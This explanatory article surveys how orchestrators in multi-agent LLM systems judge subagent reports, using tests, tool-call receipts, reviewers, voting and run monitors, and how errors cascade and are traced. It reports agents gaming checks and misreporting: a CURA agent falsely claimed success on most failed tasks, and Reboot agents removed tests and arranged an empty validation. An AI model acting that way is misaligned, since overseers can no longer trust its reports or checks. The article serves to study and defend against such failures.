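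These results limit how much we can expect better reporting to help, because an orchestrator may know about an obstacle and still be unable to remove it. An orchestrator without web access can only send another subagent and include what it has learned in the new brief. Passing on the subagents' full records might help more, but it would use up much of the context that delegation saves.

### Accepting wrong reports and rejecting right ones

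The orchestrator can err by accepting a wrong report or rejecting a right one. Let *q* be the probability that the report is right, given everything the orchestrator can see. The earlier rule for assigning tasks still applies, except that the company has already paid for the subagent's work. If a right answer is still worth €10 and a wrong one still does €20 of harm, accepting the report is worthwhile when *q* is above two-thirds.

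In the invented example, the HR and finance subagents together answered 885 of the 1,000 leave questions correctly. If all the reports look alike, *q* is 88.5% for each, and the orchestrator should accept them all. The company then gains €6,550, ignoring the cost of the subagents. If the orchestrator knows which subagent wrote each report, it should reject the 100 from finance, because only 30% of those are right. It then accepts 45 wrong reports instead of 115, and although it rejects 30 right ones, the gain rises to €7,650. In the contract test, the approval agent rarely knew which subagent had written a report.

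To do better still, the orchestrator would have to tell finance's 30 right answers from its 70 wrong ones. That requires evidence or some knowledge of the company's leave policy, and an orchestrator often delegates a question because it lacks that knowledge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes the same problem for language models that grade other models' answers. A grader without the relevant knowledge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible invention, so the paper's system lets the grader search the web.

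An orchestrator's own memory can also mislead it. In *Lost in Delegation*, a gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator thought it was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Always deferring to subagents would have prevented this error, but it would not have caught a subagent's wrong date of 1913 for *The Calamity Club*.

Such rejections were rare in that study. Orchestrators doubted or contradicted 2.6% of subagents' answers before the cutoff and 3.2% after it. They challenged only 0.3% and 0.2% of correct answers, so most challenges were to wrong answers. But they left most wrong answers unchallenged. If about three-quarters of the subagents' answers before the cutoff were right, orchestrators challenged only about one in ten of the wrong ones.

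More often, an orchestrator delegated the same task again without comment. GPT-5 did this for up to 54% of tasks on older growth rates. Across all models, orchestrators repeated the request after 6.6% of answers before the cutoff and 8.6% after it. The rates for correct answers were nearly the same, at 6.4% and 8.8%. Repeating a request can catch an error, but these orchestrators seem to have had little idea which answers to check.

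A stronger orchestrator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that when a weaker model reads the evidence, a strong orchestrator's error rate can move towards the weaker model's. A survey of methods for training orchestrators, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found none that explicitly models how uncertain subagents' claims are. It calls the usual method of having a language model summarise the results "lossy and uncalibrated".

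### When one of several answers is right

Asking several agents the same question gives the system more answers to compare, but it still has to identify the right one. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a team of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. The models worked without a central orchestrator. They proposed answers, read one another's and voted, and the model that won the vote wrote the final answer.

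At least one model was right on 95.5% of the 198 questions, but the system as a whole was right on 87.4%, getting 25 wrong. In 16 of those 25, at least one model had the right answer, and in five of the 16, at least two did. The system answered only about three more questions correctly than Gemini did alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions inflate the 95.5%, so even a perfect judge of reasoning might not reach it.

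One of the failures shows how a convincing report can lead the system to choose a wrong answer. The question asked how many of six stars a certain spectrograph could detect. Claude correctly answered two, because one star was so bright that it would overload the detector. The other three models answered three. The system chose Gemini's answer, citing its "accurate and comprehensive reasoning". It also said that Gemini had accounted for the overload, although Tian and colleagues report that only Claude did.

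Knowing who wrote each answer did not make it easier for the models in this system to choose one. When they could see one another's names, GPT-5's answer won on 40.9% of questions, up from 29.8%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. Three of the four models voted for their own answers more often. An orchestrator that hasn't submitted its own answer may use names better, particularly if it has records of each subagent's past results.

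The gap can be far larger with small models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team of agents running Ministral-3-8B attempted a set of hard arithmetic problems. On 53.0% of them, at least one agent produced the right answer, but the team's final answer after debate was right on only 20.7%.

In other cases, none of the subagents has found the right answer, so the orchestrator can't choose it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined errors made by majority votes among three agents on multi-step reasoning questions. In 83.1% of those errors, none of the three agents had found the right answer. Choosing better among the agents' answers could have corrected at most the other 16.9%.

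## Checks that can expose a wrong result

An orchestrator that can't judge a report by reading it can test the result with a program, have a second agent review it, or ask other agents the same question. Each of these checks misses some wrong results and flags some right ones.

### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose 10% of results are wrong, and a check flags 70% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones. For 1,000 results, the counts are as follows.

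| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 44% of the flagged results are wrong (70 of 160), so a flag is a reason to look further rather than proof of an error. Of the results that pass, 3.6% are still wrong (30 of 840).

Let *w* be the share of results that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong results that the check flags, *f* the share of right results that it flags, and *k* the cost of checking one result. If the orchestrator discards whatever the check flags, it avoids the harm *L* from each wrong result it catches and loses the value *V* of each right result it throws away. The check is worth its cost when

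*wdL* − (1 − *w*)*fV* > *k*

At the earlier prices (€10 for a right answer and €20 of harm from a wrong one), the left side is €1.40 − €0.90, so the check is worth up to €0.50 per result if flagged results are discarded. If the orchestrator can instead get a correct answer to each flagged question for €3, the check is worth up to €1.62 per result.

If the orchestrator discards results that fail this check, the check is useful only when between 6.7% and 60% of results are wrong. Below that range, the right answers it discards are worth more than the harm it prevents. Above it, fewer than two-thirds of the results that pass are right, so the orchestrator should reject everything. In the invented leave example, the HR subagent is wrong 5% of the time and the finance subagent 70%, so both fall outside the range. If the orchestrator can't tell their reports apart, the check gains €725 on 1,000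 questions, which is less than the €1,100 gained by knowing which subagent wrote each report.

### Wrong results and mismatches

A check may detect a wrong result, a competence mismatch or both. In the example, HR gave 45 wrong answers without a mismatch, and finance gave 30 right answers despite one.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or other executable condition | A condition that a program can evaluate | Errors outside the condition | Wrong results |
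| Matching claims to quoted evidence | The source, and the exact passage | Misread, outdated or selectively quoted sources | Unsupported results, whether right or wrong |
| Record of tool calls | A log the subagent can't alter, and a list of required steps | Errors made after the required steps | Mismatches in access or tools, even when the result is right |
| Review by a second agent | A reviewer with the necessary knowledge and access | Errors that look plausible to the reviewer | Mainly wrong results |
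| Agreement between agents | Several answers | Errors that the agents share | Wrong results |
| Monitor trained on past runs | Records of earlier work | Quick failures with no sign of trouble | Signs of difficulty, whatever the result |

### Tests and other executable conditions

A program can run code, add up a column or confirm that a cited page exists. These checks don't require a judgment about the subagent, and they can detect a wrong result whatever the cause.

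Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) built Reboot around this idea, as described in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. Reboot translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. All its agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each attempt, the agent doing the work reports one of five statuses, which the system treats only as a claim.

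| Reported status | What may be true instead | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The work is incomplete | One agent runs the tests and another reviews the code, and both must approve |
| More work needed | The agent is making no progress | A manager agent compares the attempts and suggests a next step |
| Blocked | The agent could continue | The manager suggests a next step, or asks for outside help if the agent is going in circles |
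| Infeasible | Another approach exists | The manager asks for outside help |
| Error | | The manager resumes or restarts the agent |

In one run, a worker reported that it was infeasible to remove the code that bypassed Rust's safety checks. The user overrode this and suggested another approach. The worker then repeatedly reported that it had finished, although the validator kept reporting that such code remained. The manager eventually noticed the loop and asked for help. Across six programs, managers asked for help 125 times. Another agent resolved 96 of these requests and a person handled the other 29.

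The six programs had between 6,000 and 23,000 lines of C. The translations passed all 1,688 test files available during the work. Wang and colleagues then ran 1,096 tests that the system had not been given, and the translations failed 276 of them. Pass rates ranged from 62% to 92%. The expected outputs came from the original C programs, so each failure was a real difference in behaviour. The earlier tests had run 74% to 88% of the lines in the C code, but an agent that revises its work until certain tests pass may fix only the errors that those tests reveal.

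The agents running the tests can also fail. One validator removed 21 tests that it should have updated. In a separate experiment, the system had to translate the largest program in one piece instead of feature by feature. The worker first called the original C program instead of translating it, and the system caught this. On the second attempt, the manager told the validator and the reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. This empty validation satisfied a fixed rule that work must be validated before it can proceed. The translation passed only 50 of the 83 visible test files. A test is therefore independent only if the agents whose work depends on the outcome can't change the tests or the instructions for running them.

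### Evidence and records of tool calls

Many answers have no test but can be checked against a source. If a report includes an exact quotation, a program can confirm that the words appear in the source. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) points out that a citation and a log can both be genuine and still belong to a different claim. Its system links each claim to an exact passage, the tool calls that led to it and the version of the source. The version matters for the HR subagent that read an outdated handbook, because its quotation of "14 weeks" would match that handbook. Matching text also can't establish that a passage supports the claim. For example, an exact quotation about part-time employees may not answer a question about full-time ones.

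Records of tool calls are more useful when the surrounding software writes them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software signs a receipt for every tool call with a key that the model can't access, then compares the claims in the model's response with the receipts. Basu tested the system on 1,800 responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of misreported counts. The planted errors belonged to categories the system was designed to detect, so it may perform worse on naturally occurring errors.

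The finance subagent gave a number that no tool had returned, but it made no false statement about its tools. Basu's system would label the number "ungrounded" at best. To establish that a necessary step is missing, a program needs a list of required steps and has to search the whole record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks the cited entries to confirm that a tool call was made, but searches all recorded calls to confirm that one is missing.

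*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) uses such a list to decide whether an agent has finished. The agent must continue until it can cite, for every required claim, a successful tool call that belongs to the task and covers the right subject and dates. For the leave question, the list could require only a successful reading of the current handbook. The finance subagent would fail this check even if it had guessed 16 weeks. The guarantee depends on the list being correct. If someone had listed the payroll ledger by mistake, the check would accept evidence from the wrong document.

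A simpler check, only of whether the subagent opened any edition of the handbook, would flag all 100 of finance's answers in the example, 70 of them wrong, but would pass HR's 45 wrong answers. It is worth €1,100, the same as knowing who wrote each report, and costs almost nothing to run.

The record has to show in enough detail what each call accomplished. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about batches of welds, such as which of eight welds was made with the most worn tool. The agents got readings from a fixed monitoring program, and the researchers computed the correct answers from the same program, so any failure had to come from how the agent gathered or combined the readings.

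An audit of 72 attempts found 15 failures. In ten, the agent never obtained the reading needed to determine the answer. In four, it had the reading but still named the wrong weld. In the remaining one, the model o4-mini invented inputs for a tool that takes none. The software rejected seven of its eight calls to that tool with an error message, but the model named a weld anyway.

Nine of the 15 wrong answers were the first weld on the list. In each case, GPT-4.1 or its smaller version had loaded all eight welds before reading any, and the tools kept only the last one loaded. A check that the agent had called the classification tool could have passed such an attempt, because the record contained a successful call. A better check would require a successful reading for each weld. The first weld was the correct answer to another question, so an agent that defaulted to it there would have received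 full marks.

These failures are partly due to old models and an awkward tool. In the main test, three Claude models answered all 54 questions correctly. When Ajenifujah and colleagues later stopped GPT-4.1 from making several tool calls at once, it answered all 60 questions correctly, compared with 25 under the default setting.

### Review by a second agent

A second agent can assess qualities that no program can test, such as whether an explanation follows from its evidence. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit as

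gain = precision − accuracy

where accuracy is the share of all results that are right, and precision is the share of accepted results that are right. The gain is the improvement from having the first agent try again until the reviewer accepts a result, with no limit on attempts. In the opening example, accuracy is 90% and precision is 96.4%, so the gain is 6.4 percentage points. Trying again helps only if the answers vary. A finance subagent that returns "12 weeks" every time will never give the reviewer anything better to accept.

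A study of 37 models on nine benchmarks found that models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from a reviewer in a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. One possible reason for the small gains from self-review is that newer reasoning models already check their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3. Review helped more on mathematics and logic tasks than on others. The models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for current systems.

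*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides better evidence about recent reviewers by comparing models' judgements with people's. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The reviewers mainly erred by treating partial evidence as sufficient or by adding requirements that weren't in the task.

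A second reviewer is more valuable when it misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers each catch 70 of 100 wrong results and their misses are independent, nine get past both, compared with 30 if they miss the same ones. But independent reviewers also flag more right results by mistake. If each has a 10% false-alarm rate on 900 right results, together they would flag 171, compared with 90 if they flag the same ones.

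A reviewer can be outside its competence for the same reason as the subagent. If it can't access a handbook that the task depends on, telling it to look for bugs may lower its confidence but won't give it the information in the handbook.

### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

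3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

| | Independent errors | Agents always err together |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |
| All three agree | 52% | 100% |
| Answer is wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 20% |

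Unanimous answers can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, and an orchestrator that sees only the answers may not know which. Three copies of the finance subagent would all return "12 weeks". If the orchestrator asked two copies and the HR subagent, a majority vote would reject the HR subagent's correct answer.

Researchers often express correlated errors as a number of effective votes. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models always err together, the number is

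*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent votes would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong.

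Part of this correlation may come from the questions. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the sampled questions had divided them. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that a minority of people also chose.

Studies using questions with more definite answers also find that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined trading predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The correlation between the models was 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the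 64.9% expected if the votes had been independent. The high correlation is less surprising in this case because an unexpected market movement would make all three wrong.

Adding more models can't help with a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that every model failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no vote or router that has to choose one of their answers could score above 94.8%. All the models were wrong on 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of science questions without multiple-choice options. The mathematics figure is based on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The 5.2% rate is still more than twice what Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so measuring pairs can underestimate how often a large group will all fail together.

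Using stronger models may not make errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were wrong, the more accurate ones agreed with each other more often.

Voting works better when wrong answers vary. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the right answer can be the most common one even when fewer than half the agents find it, if the others make different mistakes. Different mistakes are plausible in a long calculation but less likely on a question like the one about leave, where the agents may all give the same familiar number.

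Shared evidence also affects which votes an orchestrator should check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the results for nine simulated agents answering yes-or-no questions. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same flawed evidence. If that evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, the orchestrator should check close votes first. If it makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong. Checking close votes first then leaves 10.0% of final answers wrong, compared with 9.4% when the same number of votes are checked at random and 6.7% when unanimous votes are checked first.

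That calculation didn't involve real agents, and an orchestrator would need records of past errors to know which situation it was in. Even without those records, it could compare the agents' sources before counting their votes, because three answers based on one document provide much less confirmation than three based on separate documents.

### A monitor trained on past runs

A monitor looks for signs of trouble in how a subagent works. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) described such a monitor and tested it on an agent that completed 361 desktop computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. They also compared the agent's own reports with those of a weaker agent on the same tasks.

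| | Agent based on qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were correct | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Declarations of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. It falsely claimed success on 64 of its 71 failed tasks, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Yet its reasoning sometimes included remarks like "I've been going in circles". An earlier stage of the same system did better at recognising impossible tasks, refusing 20 of 27 before the work began.

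The weaker agent's 142 declarations of failure may show less self-knowledge than they seem to. It reached the 100-step limit on 147 tasks, and those tasks and the 214 it claimed to have completed add up to exactly 361, so it probably declared failure when it had run out of steps. The two agents also differ in much more than ability, so the comparison can't show that greater ability made the stronger one less willing to admit failure.

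CURA raises an alarm while the agent is working. At each step *t*, it combines six signals into a score *S*ₜ. The signals include how much text the agent produces, how often it uses phrases such as "different approach", and how far the screen differs from what usually happens in successful runs. The monitor then updates a running total:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a statistical method that keeps a running total of how odd each step looks. One odd step has little lasting effect because the total falls again when the following steps look normal, but a series of odd steps pushes it past a threshold and triggers the alarm.

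Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that were not used to train the monitor. The method guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than a chosen share of successful runs, such as 10%, will trigger an alarm, as long as future successful runs resemble the earlier ones. It does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

At that limit, the alarm flagged 30 failed runs (42.3% of failures) and 19 successful ones (6.6% of successes), so 61% of the flagged runs were failures. The flagged failures still had a median of 31 steps left to run. Of the 312 runs it did not flag, 13% were failures, compared with 20% of all runs.

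Simpler measures provide much of this information. After a run ended, the amount of text an agent had produced separated failures from successes almost as well as the full set of signals (AUROC 0.80 against 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance). CURA's advantage was clearer during a run, when it caught 41% of failures in held-out tests, compared with 34% for an alarm based on text length alone. Run length is also a useful signal, since the stronger agent's claims of completion were right 88% of the time within the first ten steps but only 41% of the time after fifty.

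The monitor works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, 22% on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks, where the agent often stopped quickly and confidently. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. The monitor would probably miss the finance subagent's failure too, because the subagent answered after two tool calls.

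A company would also have to recalibrate the threshold after changing its agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave the system a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

### Tasks with no cheap test

An orchestrator may not recognise which tasks require judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. If the firm gave that question to a program that only looked for the word "conflict", the program would approve disclosures that no one had properly assessed.

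Rhodes asked four models to separate conditions that a fixed procedure could settle from those that needed judgement. The models agreed on clear cases but not on real rules. Of 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable by a fixed procedure and Llama 3.1 classified 145. Of 73 conditions from an AI agent's own rules, GPT-4o classified 62 as checkable and Llama 48, so no model was consistently the most cautious. Even when all four agreed that one of the agent's rules was checkable, they were right only 83% of the time. A model supplied most of the reference labels, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but the disagreements between the models don't depend on those labels.

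Rhodes recommends writing the proposed check and testing it. The check has to use data that the agent can't alter, and its result has to change when the relevant facts change. This test rejected most of the conditions that the models had wrongly agreed were checkable, though it also rejected some good ones. Asking another model to confirm the classification didn't work, because that model could share the blind spot.

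The orchestrator has to find a competent judge for the conditions that need judgement, and a general model may be a poor substitute for an expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that the grades a model gave to answers on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from those of the official examiners.

A competent judge can be expensive and may need the same documents and skills as the original task. Checking can still be easier than doing the work. A reviewer who receives a page number can verify an answer of "16 weeks" in seconds, while the subagent may have had to search the whole handbook. But if a contract review omits a defect, the reviewer has to read the contract again to find it.

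A record of tool calls can help even when a simple program can't judge the result itself. In the contract test, such a program could not decide whether the data clause was acceptable, but it could check whether the reviewer had searched the company's policies. This check would have flagged every review by the generalist, which had no tool for searching them, even if the review happened to identify the defect. But it would have passed a legal reviewer that searched the policies and then misread them.

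## How an unnoticed error spreads, and how it is traced back

An error that passes every check spreads into the later steps that rely on it, which is called a cascade. Suppose the orchestrator accepts the finance subagent's answer of 12 weeks, then asks one subagent to plan cover for the absent employee and another to write the employee a letter. Even if both do their own jobs perfectly, the plan and the letter will be wrong by four weeks. When someone notices the mistake, the company has to work backwards from the letter to find where it began.

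### When every step has to be right

Suppose a job has *n* steps, all of which must be right, and step *i* is right with probability *r*ᵢ. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole job is right is

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

If each step is independently right 85% of the time, a three-step job succeeds 61% of the time and a ten-step job 20%. For a ten-step job to succeed 90% of the time, each step must be right about 99% of the time. One step outside a subagent's competence can lower the success rate more than all the other steps combined. If two steps are right 95% of the time and a third only 30%, the job succeeds 27% of the time.

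Real systems often break the assumptions behind this formula. The following figures are for three steps at 85%.

| Assumption | Chance that the job is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 61% |
| Two subagents do each step independently, and the orchestrator always recognises a right result | 93% |
| The orchestrator finds and repairs 70% of errors | 87% |
| The steps always fail together | 85% |
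| No two steps ever fail in the same job | 55% |

Redundancy gives the highest figure only because the example assumes an orchestrator that can always recognise a right result. Shared errors make a vote less useful, but in a chain they reduce the number of failed jobs, because the steps go wrong on the same jobs. If all three steps rely on the same handbook and go wrong only when it is outdated, the job is right 85% of the time.

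*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how far errors multiply when a central agent detects them at a constant rate. That assumption is unrealistic for competence mismatches. An orchestrator might catch 70% of all errors but almost none about parental leave because, like the subagent, it can't open the handbook.

### Faults planted in a chain of calculations

OrchestraBench, whose routing test exposed the weakness of keyword rules, also includes experiments on how errors spread. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do a chain of calculations, each using the previous result. They altered the prompts to imitate five kinds of problem between agents, and ran each kind 30 times. They then repeated the experiment, presenting the same calculations as a loan application passing through four members of staff.

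| Planted fault | Right final answer, arithmetic | Right final answer, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs from subagents | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed in the arithmetic version, the model did the calculation by hand. It sometimes guessed the intended operation when the instruction was ambiguous. The other three faults caused no visible failure, and the model never recovered from them. Retrying reproduced these hidden faults, because they were still in the prompt, and only delayed their detection.

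The results were similar for a stronger and a weaker Claude model. Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 3 of 30 runs but handled ambiguous instructions less well than Sonnet.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues planted a fault in the first step of chains of different lengths. Excluding tool failures, which never spread, the mean number of corrupted later steps rose from 0.93 in three-step chains to 4.67 in seven-step chains. Much of this growth follows from the task's design, because each step needs the previous result and a wrong value that the model doesn't correct must corrupt everything after it. For the three hidden faults, the count was always exactly two less than the length of the chain. The model's behaviour could affect the count only when the fault was an ambiguous instruction. Ambiguous instructions corrupted an average of 3.7 later steps in the seven-step chains,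 compared with five for the hidden faults.

The experiment therefore can't show how fast errors spread in ordinary work, where a later step may not need the earlier result or may have another source for it. It also used one model to play every part instead of using separate agents.

In a follow-up test of what stops a cascade, Chen and colleagues told the model that it could correct anomalies and gave it the right value from the earlier step. It then recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. When it had the same permission but not the right value, it recovered from 8%, no better than usual, because it had nothing to compare the wrong value with.

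### What later agents catch

Later agents had more chances to stop errors in the simulated companies that Ma and colleagues built. In one company, agents passed a discount request through meeting summaries, a customer database and an email to the customer. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary left out the committee's lack of approval, the database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email told the customer that the company had approved the discount.

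Only 3 of 146 first summaries misstated whether the discount had been approved, but 43 of 150 database entries did. Each handoff could turn a tentative statement into a settled one. In 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared during a handoff, the workflow caught it before it reached the customer.

In another company, an assistant passed employees' questions to specialist agents that could read restricted records. A specialist could have checked what the employee was allowed to see, but none did in 90 runs. The assistant passed on 70 of the 73 replies that disclosed restricted information. In the contract test, by contrast, only 6 of 240 runs failed at every stage. An extra agent in a chain may therefore stop most errors or almost none, depending on whether it has the information and instructions to check what it receives.

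### How error amplification differs between teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, and gave every system the same tools and a similar computing budget. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and are no longer the strongest available.

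| Structure | How results are combined | Tasks solved | Error amplification, from records of the work | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | A program joins the agents' outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | The agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator checks and combines the reports | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
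| Hybrid | An orchestrator, with some discussion between subagents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues define the amplification factor as the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the agents' text. A factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean that a team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table, calculated from the average success rates, gives slightly lower ratios.

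The factor also did little to predict performance. Kim and colleagues gave each structure the same value on every benchmark, and the factor had no significant effect of its own once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. The safest conclusion is that combining subagents' outputs without comparing them does harm. An orchestrator that checks the outputs removes most of that harm, but a team with such an orchestrator solves no more tasks on average than a single agent.

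An orchestrator reduced some kinds of error more than others. Independent teams omitted earlier information at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Accumulated numerical errors fell much less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. The benefit also varied greatly by task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where subagents could research different topics in parallel, but 50% worse on a crafting game in which each move depended on the last.

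### Naming the responsible agent and step

Researchers call finding the error behind a failed run failure attribution. It means using the run's record to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's error at step *t* decisive if the run would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps allowed to adjust. If a run contains several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

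Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Labelling them took three experts a total of 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could find the agents and steps the experts had labelled. In one method, GPT-4o read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time until it found a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error.

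No method was best at finding both the right agent and the right step. Reading the whole log identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 8.7%, which was worse than guessing at random (11.6%). Reading step by step found the right step in 14.2% of cases but the right agent in only 32.1%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all the methods found the right step in close to 0% of cases. The methods were more useful when their results were combined across failures. For the one hand-built system in the benchmark, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

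The logs caused part of the difficulty because they contained what each agent produced but not everything it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this made at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three systems and a full record of each agent's instructions, inputs and tool results. An agent that could search the record was much better at attributing failures when it had the full record than when it had only part of it.

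| What the attributing agent could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

These figures are for cases where the attributing agent also knew the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. A company investigating a complaint may know the right answer, but one looking for unnoticed errors will not.

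Early errors can be especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, the attributing agent found the decisive step in 52% of cases when it came in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it came in the first third. This makes misrouting hard to trace, because it often happens near the start and shows its effects much later.

The best step-level results on Who&When come from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their system works backwards from the visible failure to find which earlier steps supplied the information behind it. It then works forwards to distinguish the step that introduced an error from steps that passed it on, and also checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model judges whether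 correcting each one would have prevented the failure. The method improved on the previous best by 3.45 percentage points for the hand-built system and 4.40 for the automatically generated ones.

Liao and colleagues did not rerun the tasks to confirm those judgements, and the Who&When labels are also based on experts' opinions. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with the experts, who may have been wrong about what would have made a run succeed.

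### Several errors in one run

Naming one decisive step can hide other errors that also need repair. *ASCon* (2026) therefore defines the answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, also tried to find every error in a run, using links between types of error. They linked type A to type B if A usually came first and

*P*(B | A) − *P*(B | not A)

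was large enough, meaning that B was more common in runs that contained A. They tested some of the links by repairing an error of type A and having a model redo the later reasoning, to see whether B disappeared.

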